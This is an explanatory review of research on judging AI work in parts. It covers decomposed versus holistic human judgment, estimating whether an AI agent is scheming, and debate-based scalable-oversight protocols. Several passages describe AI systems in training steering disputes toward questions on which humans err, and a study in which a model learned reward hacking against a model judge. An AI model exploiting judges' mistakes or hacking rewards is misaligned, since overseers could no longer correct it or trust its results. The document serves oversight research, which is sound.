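Instead of using a rule, the company could give all the leaf answers to an experienced engineer and ask for an overall verdict. Psychologists have compared the two approaches for decades, mostly in medicine, hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies with 25 samples of workers or students. In each study, experts and a formula made predictions from information such as test scores and interviews. The researchers then measured how well each set of predictions correlated with what happened later, where a correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

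| Outcome | Correlation, formula | Correlation, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Experts generally had as much information as the formula, and often more. The size of the formulas' advantage is less certain than its direction. Many formulas used weights fitted to people whose results were already known, and such weights are less accurate for new groups. With the harshest correction for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it did not reverse. Experts were clearly more accurate in one small sample, where university staff predicted the success of 38 students with a correlation of 0.74, against 0.54 for the formula.

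Formulas have a smaller advantage over human judgment in medicine and psychology. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

Part of the explanation is that experts are inconsistent. They may give an interview a lot of weight for one candidate and hardly any for the next. Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgments predicted better than the expert did. The formula uses no information that the expert lacks, so its advantage must come from applying the same weights every time. The shop could build a similar formula by using a senior engineer's past verdicts to estimate how much weight the engineer gives each leaf answer.

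The formula can be simple. In five of the job-performance samples, researchers gave every measure equal weight, and the formula still beat the experts each time. But in the shop's scoring list, equal weights put a neat but insecure change ahead of a secure but messy one. The likely difference is that good job candidates tend to do fairly well on most measures, so changing the weights alters few rankings. Security and neat formatting are much less closely related, so their weights matter more.

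These studies compare ways of combining information. They support having people answer the leaf questions and using a rule to combine the answers, but they do not test whether people judge the parts better than the whole. Two papers by the psychologist Hal Arkes and others come closer to testing that.

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, declined to replace overall ratings of grant proposals with separate ratings of each criterion because nobody had compared the two on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) therefore reports a test at scientific conventions, where people rated talks either once overall or on five criteria. In four of six sessions, raters who used the criteria agreed more with one another, and three of these differences were statistically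 significant. For posters, the criteria again produced more agreement, but not significantly more. Some increase in agreement would be expected just from combining five ratings instead of using one. More agreement also doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate, since five criteria that leave out originality could lead raters to agree on the wrong talk.

*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) used ratings of colleges and job applicants. In the college studies, scores built from separate ratings matched the colleges' listed characteristics more closely than overall ratings did. They also matched people's own choices between pairs of colleges more closely when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. Participants still preferred to give overall ratings in all three studies. One hypothesis was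 that overall ratings make it easier for people to count appealing considerations that should not count. The results for job applicants gave this some support, because separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant information.

The same freedom lets a reviewer act on a relevant consideration that no item covers. A formula cannot respond to passwords in a log file if none of its inputs concerns logs, but an engineer who reads the change might notice them. The hiring research gives this objection to formulas little support. Experts in many of the studies had information that the formula lacked and still did worse, and the research that Kuncel and colleagues cite found that experts' insights beyond a simple formula added little or nothing to its accuracy.

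But a correlation across hundreds of job applicants is a poor measure of how well a judge catches rare disasters. An expert who is slightly erratic about ordinary candidates but catches the one fraud among 500 will have a lower correlation than the formula, even if the fraud would have cost more than all the other mistakes together. Code review is more like catching frauds than ranking candidates, because one unlisted fault can matter more than everything on the list. An AI system in training may also learn to produce faults that the list doesn't cover.

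Kuncel and colleagues also respond to a related objection, that a formula goes out of date as circumstances change. They say that the qualities that make a good manager have stayed much the same for decades, and that an expert who sees a real change should adjust the formula's weights rather than overrule individual results. The first reply doesn't apply to software written by AI systems, because developers replace those systems every few months, but the second does. An engineer who spots the log file can add a question about logs to the list, and that question will then apply to every later change.

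### Contested judgments and correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues consider a much harder root question: whether the next version of an AI agent is scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. In the plan they examine, the current agents do a growing share of the research on this question, and someone combines the findings into a probability that the next agent is safe. They doubt that existing decomposition schemes can produce a reliable figure, because some subtasks will still need judgments on which experts disagree, and because the schemes cannot properly combine probabilities whose errors are correlated.

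As an example of a contested subtask, Bowkis and colleagues ask how relevant an experiment on one AI model is for deciding whether a different agent is scheming. The question is narrow, but it is hard to see how anyone would look up the answer. They use the history of science as evidence that experts can misjudge such matters together. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 counted against the ether, but physicists gave it up only after Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

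The ether example illustrates the difficulty Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. Michelson and Morley answered a narrow question by measurement, but physicists still took many years to settle what the answer implied. A decomposition can make the measurement a leaf question, but judging its relevance is also a leaf question, and possibly the hardest one. Because the ether is a large theory rather than a leaf question, the example doesn't show how often experts would be wrong about narrow questions.

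Decomposition can lower accuracy even if people can judge each subtask more easily than the main task, though Bowkis and colleagues accept that it remains useful in that case. Suppose a reviewer who judges a safe change as a whole is right 70% of the time. If reviewers are right about each of the ten conditions 95% of the time, the combined answer for a safe change is right only 60% of the time. To match the holistic judgment, they would have to be right about each condition 96.5% of the time.

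The parts don't always have to be easier than the whole question. If eleven independent signs each point to the right answer 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time, even though no single sign is more reliable than the holistic judgment. Whether the parts are easy enough therefore depends on how hard each one is, how their errors are related, and the rule for combining the answers.

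The argument about correlation is the more convincing of the two. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Suppose each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming, and that both possibilities started out equally likely. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to 0.1%.

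Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the results would look equally reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The odds in favour of safety are then only about 10 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 9%, roughly ninety times as high as before. It would still be about 9% with a hundred such papers. A reviewer who checked each paper separately could miss the error, which is treating the papers as independent evidence.

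Bowkis and colleagues warn that papers in a group can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. Checking pairs for correlations can therefore miss the problem. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records how each lands and whether they match. Knowing one of these three results doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third.

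Their claim is weaker for checklists. Suppose ten faults could each make a code change dangerous, and each has a 1% chance of being present. The chance that at least one is present is at most 10%, however the faults are correlated, so the company can act on that figure. Nothing similar works for the ten papers. The cautious course there is to count them as one, which leaves a one-in-three chance of scheming and ignores any independent evidence they contain.

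Safety engineers sometimes map such dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which uncertainties depend on which others. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but someone still has to judge how strongly two papers depend on the same theory, which is another contested leaf question. An agent could instead select a few key papers, which would leave fewer correlations to model, but people would have to trust its selection.

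Researchers can test proposals like these without waiting for a scheming agent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts tasks that have complicated correlations but are easy for specialists to judge. Researchers could treat the specialists' answers as ground truth and measure how much each way of splitting and recombining the task improves the non-experts' accuracy.

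## Experiments in which people judge AI work in pieces

A direct test of decomposition would have people judge the same AI work both as a whole and in parts, then score their judgments against reliable answers. Several teams have come close to this design using programs, web searches and conversations, and their results vary widely by task.

Ought, an American non-profit, ran early trials of what it called factored evaluation. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), its researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was valid. Participants caught some false claims because a step looked implausible. But they disagreed so often about individual steps that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.

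### Finding a fault once the work is in pieces

Programs suit such experiments because hidden tests can show whether someone has fixed a fault. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, recruited 30 programmers to repair flawed solutions that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. Eleven were experts, six of them medallists at national or international olympiads. The other nineteen could barely solve hard problems. Some programs were left whole, and others were split into small functions, each with a name and a description of what it did. The researchers rejected any divided version that behaved differently from the original on test cases, so dividing a program did not remove its faults.

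Experts fully repaired 56.7% of the undivided programs and 90% of the divided ones. Non-experts went from 30% to 63.3%, slightly above the experts' result on undivided programs. There were 30 test problems, so each group fully repaired ten more programs. People also worked faster when the programs were divided. Non-experts' repairs passed 68% of the tests after 12 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for undivided programs, so extra time can't explain the improvement. Dividing the programs hardly helped on problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes. Similarly, splitting the almanac questions helped most where people knew least.

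Dividing one program into parts put two special cases, empty piles and equal piles, in separate functions. People who saw the two functions side by side quickly realised that a third special case was missing. A reviewer who received only one would have had nothing to compare it with.

Dividing the program helped most when GPT-4 chose the divisions using a few examples by the researchers and records of earlier repairs, including what had helped or hindered the people who made them. It helped less when GPT-4 had only the examples, or when a fixed rule moved every condition and loop into its own function.

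People could not tell in advance which decompositions would help. When asked to pick the more helpful of two, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, reached 62.5% after seeing examples of past repairs. A company may therefore learn nothing by asking its reviewers which of two sets of leaf questions looks more useful.

However, the programmers could always see and run the whole program, so none of them judged a function in isolation. The experiment is therefore better evidence for dividing up the work than for dividing up the judgment.

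People who checked an AI agent's web searches gained much less. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with twelve people, on Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent could not find the price for a young visitor, so it estimated one, and only three of the six people noticed.

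The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable.

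The last study balanced the tasks across displays, and most of the advantage disappeared. Each participant checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They had the agent's ordinary log for all eight, and for four they also had lists of assumptions and requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. People judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the log alone and 77.1% with the lists, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that people wrongly rejected two more correct answers when they had only the log. With either display, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers.

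People seemed more confident in their mistakes with the lists. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the lists and 3.6 with the log. Those who correctly caught an error took 230 seconds with the lists and 271 with the log. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The confidence interval for the first difference barely excludes zero, and the interval for the second includes it.

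Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks added to the false confidence. The researchers had written the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. In effect, the agent answered the leaf questions and people only reviewed its answers. Many participants also repeated the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a benefit that the lists would have for someone in a hurry.

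### When people answer only some of the parts

Two experiments come closer to the oversight schemes, because people answered subquestions and a language model combined the replies. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine subtasks, answered them all and stated its confidence in each answer. Online workers then answered the subtasks on which it was less than 80% confident, and the model combined their answers with its own. The researchers tried this on 122 test questions about which the model was especially unsure. Other workers had answered the same questions whole.

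| Task | Questions | People answer the whole question | People answer the uncertain subtasks | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts on the web | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Understanding a long text | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Detecting deception by an AI | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |
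| All | 122 | 35% | 30% | 38% |

The accuracy gain that Xu and colleagues describe on these questions holds only for hybrid results, in which a rule chooses between the answer from the subtasks and the model's own answer to the whole question. Without this rule, the subtasks lowered accuracy from 35.2% to 29.5%.

The deception questions account for the whole drop. Each was about whether an AI assistant had behaved suspiciously in a conversation or a record of its work. Random guessing should get about half of such yes/no questions right, so a score of zero out of 17 can't just reflect poor judgment. The model had split the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, into subtasks, and none of them covered whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. With these questions excluded, the subtasks led to 36 correct answers out of 105 and the whole questions led to 34.

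The gain on long texts is weak evidence about human judgments, because people handled only 0.5% of those subtasks and the result equals the model's own score. On web facts, people handled nearly half of the subtasks, and the combined answers were more accurate than those of the people or the model alone. This is the most encouraging result in the table for decomposition with human answers, but the gain is only from 9 correct answers to 11.

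An overlapping team ran a much larger experiment, with 3,957 questions and 416 people, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). They changed the procedure so that the model, now Gemini, first stated the overall objective and explained how each subtask related to it. Gemini also filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit these answers, had to supply the others, and reviewed the combined answer at the end. The table shows results on the test questions, with each human answer decided by a vote of three.

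| Task | People alone | People with subtasks | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies a user preferred | 46% | 45% | 49% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 40% | 48% | 47% |
| Cultural knowledge | 71% | 73% | 67% |
| Finding facts on the web | 80% | 77% | 89% |
| Spotting deceptive messages | 47% | 48% | 43% |
| Bias and fairness | 38% | 72% | 72% |
| Safety of a household robot's plans | 85% | 84% | 84% |
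| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 61% | 72% | 72% |

Over all 3,957 questions, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. Accuracy on the deception tasks no longer collapsed, which suggests that keeping the objective in view fixed at least part of the earlier failure. But on fairness and sabotage, where accuracy rose most, people scored exactly the same as Gemini alone.

Shi and colleagues separated the questions by whether Gemini had answered them correctly. People with subtasks did 11.5 points better where Gemini was right, but their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where it was wrong. The average improved, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes, and correcting those mistakes is the main reason to have human overseers. People alone judged 89.7% of unsafe robot plans correctly, compared with 84.9% for people with subtasks, so about 50% more unsafe plans got through with subtasks,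 even though the overall score for robot plans barely changed.

The likely cause is the answers Gemini filled in. On cultural knowledge, it answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing for the person to answer. For example, in one question about preferred replies, a user had asked about harmful effects of music on hormones. Two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a movie the user had watched. The user preferred that reply, and so did all three people who judged without help. The three people with subtasks saw that Gemini had already answered, with complete confidence, that the user's message mentioned no movie, that the reply contained an irrelevant reference and that the other reply was better overall. All three chose the other reply.

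Gemini's observation about the message was correct. The movie may have come up earlier in the conversation, but neither Gemini nor the reviewers could see those earlier messages. Their absence also makes it debatable which reply the reviewers should have preferred.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an earlier fact-checking experiment, suggests that showing people an AI's answers harms their judgment more than splitting the question does. The AI system in the experiment divided sentences into factual claims, searched for evidence and rated each claim. According to Shi and colleagues, people relied on the system more sensibly when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict.

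The comparison by Shi and colleagues is large, but they collected the data in separate studies and cannot show that participants were randomly assigned to conditions. They also found that a difference in answer forms had initially looked like a difference in judgment. On the cultural knowledge task, their software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because people typed them in an unexpected format, but less than 0.1% of the answers from people with subtasks, whose form allowed less variety. This produced most of the subtasks' apparent advantage on that task until the researchers corrected it.

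### Labels on single claims

Researchers more often use decomposition to collect labels. They split an AI system's answer into atomic claims, or list the criteria it should meet, and ask people for a verdict on each. They usually report how often the labellers agree, because they seldom have anything else to compare the labels with.

Three projects from 2023 presented evidence that people label smaller units more consistently. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had people check atomic claims from AI-written biographies against Wikipedia. Two checkers gave the same label to 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which system had written the biography. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of rating how faithful a long summary is to its source. The standard deviation between raters was 18.5 points when they rated whole summaries and 6.8 when scores were built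 from clause-by-clause verdicts. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the RoSE dataset, had people check whether small facts from a reference summary appeared in an AI-written one. Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.75.

Some of this steadiness comes from averaging dozens of verdicts. Agreement was also easier because the questions were narrower. Judges checked whether a fact appeared in both summaries or whether a claim matched Wikipedia. A fact that passes the first check can still be false, and a claim that passes the second can still leave out what matters about a person's life.

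*Mind2Web 2* (2025) is a rare case in which researchers investigated whether the person or the automated verifier was wrong when the two disagreed. It tests AI systems that search the web and scores their answers with a tree of criteria that has 34 leaves on average, each of which the verifier marks yes or no. To check the verifier, a person who knew the tasks well judged 720 of the same leaves and disagreed with it on 35. An experienced developer of the automated judges reviewed these disagreements with the person and concluded that the person was wrong on 27 and the verifier on seven. Four of the verifier's errors occurred because the relevant text was in a collapsed section of a web page. The remaining disagreement arose because two sources gave different years.

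So a well-informed person was wrong on at least 27 of 720 simple checks, or 3.75%. The true figure could be higher, because the developer examined only disagreements, and a mistake that the person shared with the verifier would not have shown up. It could also be slightly lower if the developer was too kind to the verifier. If errors at this rate fall independently, a person would get all 34 leaves of an average tree right only about 27% of the time. (Many leaves in *Mind2Web 2* earn partial credit, so one mistake often changes the final score only a little.)

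Errors on individual steps can cluster in a few cases, as they did in a small test on medical images. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides the reading of a patient's successive brain scans into six steps, from locating the main abnormality to a final synthesis. To check that experts could answer such questions, a physician worked through ten cases in multiple-choice form and passed 91.7% of the steps. If the errors had been independent, the physician would have been expected to get about six cases entirely right. The physician got eight entirely right, so all five errors fell in the same two cases, which the average accuracy per step does not show.

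### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two reviewers answer a set of yes/no questions and agree on a share A of them. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Where they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. Their average accuracy can therefore be anything from

(1 − A)/2 to (1 + A)/2.

If judges agree on 90% of questions, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that the judges are accurate, although low agreement does prove that some of them are making mistakes.

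Reviewers can also agree often just because nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose 95 of the 100 claims in a report are true, and both reviewers mark everything as true without reading it. They agree perfectly and are right 95% of the time, but they catch none of the false claims. Such reviewers get no credit under measures of agreement that correct for chance. But if two reviewers check every claim carefully and share a false belief about how the shop's software cleans customers' text, their mistake can't be detected with any measure of agreement.

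*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared ratings of human forecasters' written explanations with the accuracy of their forecasts. People rated the explanations using a rubric. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, but 0.62 with the square root of the explanation's length, even though length had essentially no connection with accuracy. An automated score based on patterns in the text had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy, so the explanations contained useful information that the raters missed.

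The raters did not agree well either, scoring only 0.24 after correction for chance. Training could make their labels more consistent but no more accurate if they learned to agree by all rewarding length. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people judging AI answers used similar cues. They had a long list of criteria but merged these into a few overall impressions and relied on length and the number of references. The ratings on a twelve-item rubric may therefore all reflect the same impression.

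A rubric doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and a language model used the same rubrics to score work that participants had submitted for tasks such as inventing acronyms. The model's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.58 for image generation but only 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for acronyms. Overall, the three people agreed with one another about as weakly as the model agreed with them. Agreement this low is a reason to doubt the human scores as ground truth, as well as the model's. The paper uses human agreement as the practical ceiling for an automated scorer, which is reasonable if the aim is to imitate people.

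HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, has much more specific criteria. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 262 physicians write 48,562 of them, and a language model judges whether each answer meets them. When the researchers compared the model's judgments with those of physicians, it did at least as well as a typical physician on most topics. This makes the model a fair substitute for one more physician, but it doesn't show how often the physicians themselves were right.

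*JudgeProfile* (2026) directly compares overall and narrow questions. Seven people compared 23 pairs of AI answers. For each pair, they said which answer they preferred, then answered two or three questions about particular attributes. Agreement ranged across pairs from 40% to 100% on preference and from 58% to 100% on attributes. People also abstained less often on the attributes. The choice of pairs probably exaggerates the advantage of narrow questions. The researchers chose 21 of the 23 pairs because AI judges disagreed about which answer was preferable, and people are likely to disagree about preference on such pairs too. Everyone also stated a preference first, which may have influenced their later answers.

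### What model judges add

Experiments that compare judging work as a whole with judging it in parts use language models as judges far more often than they use people, because models are cheap and boredom doesn't affect their answers. These experiments are evidence about models, and their results can't be assumed to hold for people, since design changes in tweet labelling have affected the two differently.

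Malaquias et al. (2026) argue in *Prosa* for dividing a model's judging task, because a single overall score forces the judge to weigh many considerations at once, hides the reasons for the result and requires a strong model. They say a pass or fail on one criterion is easier to obtain. People make the same argument for leaf questions, but the experiments support it only some of the time.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares judging an answer whole with judging it claim by claim. Four models judged how well reference texts supported each answer. The researchers had constructed the examples, so they knew the correct labels. On QAMPARI, a dataset whose questions have long lists of answers, whole judgment was 1.75 to 7 points more accurate. On another dataset, its advantage came from answers that the references only partly supported, on which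 it was 14.5 to 33 points more accurate. On a third dataset, claim-by-claim judgment was at least as accurate for every model, and significantly better for two.

The rule for combining verdicts probably matters as much as the split. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) measured how well models' rankings matched human ones, on a scale where 1 means the same order. In one set of tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.536 with a single overall rubric and 0.167 with separate criteria, while a Llama model scored 0.470 and 0.166. With separate criteria, an answer counted as better only if it won or tied on every criterion, so one misjudged criterion was enough to block a correct verdict. Results on essays were mixed. The paper suggests that separate criteria are less useful where the overall instructions are already simple. Here, too, the standard was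 agreement with people, so a model would have scored lower for disagreeing with them even where its judgment was better.

### What else changed along with the splitting

Judging AI work in pieces improved people's accuracy most when they could check a piece by itself, by running a function or looking up a fact. It helped little, or made them less accurate, when the verdict depended on what the pieces were for or on something outside them, such as an assistant's hidden purpose or the earlier part of a conversation. Results were also poor on the graduate-level science questions, but there were only twelve of them, so it is hard to say why.

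Every experiment in which accuracy rose or fell changed something besides the question. The divided programs came with descriptions that the undivided ones lacked, and a clear description might help even with an undivided program. The lists of requirements included the agent's own verdicts. In both experiments with subtasks, a language model chose the split, answered most of the parts and combined the results. A wrong final answer could therefore come from the model rather than a person, and the model could also correct a person's wrong answer without anyone noticing.

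Extra effort is less likely to explain the gains in accuracy here than it was for forecasts. The programmers finished sooner with divided programs, and Shi and colleagues found that spending much more time did not consistently make people more accurate.

To isolate the effect of decomposition on human answers, researchers would have to randomly assign people to answer either the root question or its leaf questions. Both groups would need the same material and the same time, and neither could see answers from an AI system. The researchers would have to combine the leaf answers by a rule chosen beforehand and also score each one, because errors in leaf answers can cancel out when combined. Of the experiments on AI output described here, only *Mind2Web 2* counts human errors leaf by leaf, and only for one person.

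## When AI systems choose which questions people are asked

The person who checked leaf questions for *Mind2Web 2* was wrong on about 4% of them, but researchers had written those questions. In debate and similar schemes, the AI systems in training choose which leaf questions reach a person, and their rewards depend on the answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) therefore distinguishes the natural distribution, which covers the questions people normally get, from the induced distribution, which covers those they get once the debaters have learned to play well. An error rate measured on natural questions may be a poor estimate of the error rate on induced ones.

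### From 1% wrong to half wrong

Suppose reviewers at the online shop answer 10,000 ordinary questions about code changes and get 100 (1%) wrong. All 100 mistakes are among 200 questions about timing, such as what happens if two customers log in at the same instant. On these 200 questions, the reviewers do no better than guessing.

The company now trains two systems to debate code changes. Reviewers always correctly answer the 9,800 questions that aren't about timing, so a system defending a bad change gains nothing from a dispute about them. Its best chance is to write the change and argue for it so that the dispute ends on a question about timing. If it always manages this, reviewers get half of their questions wrong, even though they are as skilled as before and have seen every kind of question they are asked.

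In general, if the error rate on natural questions is ε, and the debaters make no question more than k times as common as it naturally is, the error rate on induced questions is at most

k × ε.

In the example, timing questions went from 2% of the total to 100%, so k is 50 and the limit is 50%. To be sure of an error rate below 1% after a fifty-fold shift, the company would need a natural error rate below 0.02%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 randomly chosen answers with no mistakes, compared with 300 for a rate below 1%.

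The shift can also go the other way, since a debater who is right will try to end on a question that people answer well. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a dispute over a large code change that narrows to one function, then to a library the function calls, and finally to which version of that library the live system uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change. But in a standard debate the critic can only choose among the parts the defender has written, so the defender has a lot of control over where the dispute can end.

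Training can push AI systems to exploit a judge's mistakes, at least when the judge is a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained language models on mathematics problems with known answers, using another language model to give the rewards. A model trained alone against this judge learned to earn high scores without solving the problems correctly, which is called reward hacking. Training through debate reduced reward hacking. The experiment doesn't address how quickly a system would find the weak points of human judges.

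Each human answer also matters more when there are few of them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge can reach the right verdict after inspecting very little of a debate's transcript. This reduces the work of oversight, but if a single leaf answer settles the root question and judges get that leaf wrong 50% of the time, the root answer will also be wrong 50% of the time.

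### Letting the critic overwrite some answers

Irving's post proposes a way to live with human errors whose location nobody knows. It assumes only that they are rare. If H stands for the people who answer, as before, and μ is a distribution of questions, then

Pr(H answers x wrongly) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ.

The proposal adds a rule to a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it:

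1. Bob marks some of the possible questions. Together they may make up at most a share ε of all questions, weighted by how common each one is under μ.
2. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
3. When the debate calls for a person's answer to an unmarked question, that answer stands.
4. When it calls for an answer to a marked question, Bob may replace the person's answer with any other.

To see why this helps, suppose Alice's claim is false and she would win only because people make mistakes. Those mistakes affect at most a fraction ε of the questions, so Bob can mark exactly those questions and supply the correct answers. Alice then faces a judge who makes no mistakes, and she loses.

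Bob can also abuse the rule. If Alice's claim is true, he can mark questions that people answer correctly and replace their answers with false ones. Alice therefore wins only if her argument holds up whichever questions Bob marks. Irving states that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim is robust to an ε share of errors.

If there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, Bob may mark ten. The shop's rule requires all five leaf answers to be favourable, so he could block every change by marking just one of them. Alice could instead support each condition with 21 separate questions and let the majority decide. Bob would then have to change eleven answers to overturn a condition, but he may mark only ten questions.

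This kind of redundancy is hard to get. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but neither helps much against a misconception that everybody shares. Alice's 21 questions would therefore each need to draw on different evidence.

The rule also requires a complete list of marked questions out of all possible ones, which Bob cannot write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, Cliff decides whether to mark it and is then reset to his saved state, so that he can't adjust his marks to suit the debate. To make sure that Cliff keeps to the limit, the protocol draws random questions from μ and counts how many he marks. Irving points out that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, perhaps too much. It is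 also unclear how much of the guarantee holds when the debaters have limited computing power, as they always do in practice.

### What the limit is a share of

The rule depends on μ, and neither obvious choice works well. If μ is the natural distribution, trained debaters may ask people mostly about strange cases that all fall within the ε share where people are wrong. The timing questions make up 2% of the natural total, so they would just fit at ε = 2%. If μ is the induced distribution, the company can observe it by looking at what its trained debaters ask, but it still has to assume that people are mostly right about those questions, which is what was in doubt. If it measures the error rate and then keeps training, the debaters' questions will change again.

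Chen and colleagues avoid the choice by counting errors only among the questions used in a particular computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share ε of those answers are wrong. A false result then requires more than a share ε of the recorded answers to be false, so a checker can find a false answer by drawing questions at random. If 5% of the recorded answers are false, 60 random draws will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The checker, not the AI system, decides which questions people get, and the computation is fixed before the checking starts. This method can catch a system that misreports what people would answer, but it can't catch people's own mistakes, because the checker consults the same people.

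Someone also has to choose a value for ε. In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could do this when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that a team of experts with plenty of time can sometimes produce better answers, which the company can compare with its reviewers' answers. Otherwise, the company could raise ε until the protocol stops being useful, then lower it slightly. This second method finds the largest error rate the company can guard against while keeping the protocol useful, which may be lower than its reviewers' actual error rate. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have hardly examined the human judgments on which AI training depends, so there are few figures to start from.

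Wei Dai's other objection uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. No method can answer this for every program. Suppose the root question is whether one particular program stops, and the debate can consult an oracle that knows which programs stop, instead of consulting people. Suppose also that μ gives all programs equal weight. Only a tiny share of programs are relevant to this one, so Bob can mark them all and overwrite every useful answer. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

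Wei Dai was unsure how far the analogy applies to people, but something similar could easily happen at the shop. If 0.5% of the company's questions to reviewers are about the login page, and ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite every answer about the login page, which would make those answers useless to the company.

The objection assumes that Bob marks questions after he learns the root question. In the version with Cliff he does, because the protocol saves the copy after the root question has been asked. If Bob had to mark questions earlier, he couldn't target the login page. He could still mark the questions that people get wrong, but he would have to find those errors across every subject before knowing which subject mattered.

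### Arguments that survive small changes

Overwriting answers tests whether an argument can withstand human errors. Prover-estimator debate also favours arguments that don't depend on a few answers, but for a different reason. In ordinary debate, a false claim can go unrefuted even when people answer every leaf question correctly.

Suppose Alice says that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the numbers up to its square root into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but neither can find the factor, so her opponent Bob doesn't know which claim to attack. If he picks at random, he will pick a true one 99% of the time. The judge then correctly confirms it, and Alice wins. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the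 obfuscated arguments problem.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true and says that one of them is false, but he does not have to find which one. Alice then has to pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she picks a true claim, Bob is off by only one percentage point, so she gets almost no reward. The debate continues on that claim, and in the last round the protocol compares Bob's probability with a person's answer. Alice therefore chooses which question the person answers, but she is rewarded only where she can show that Bob is wrong.

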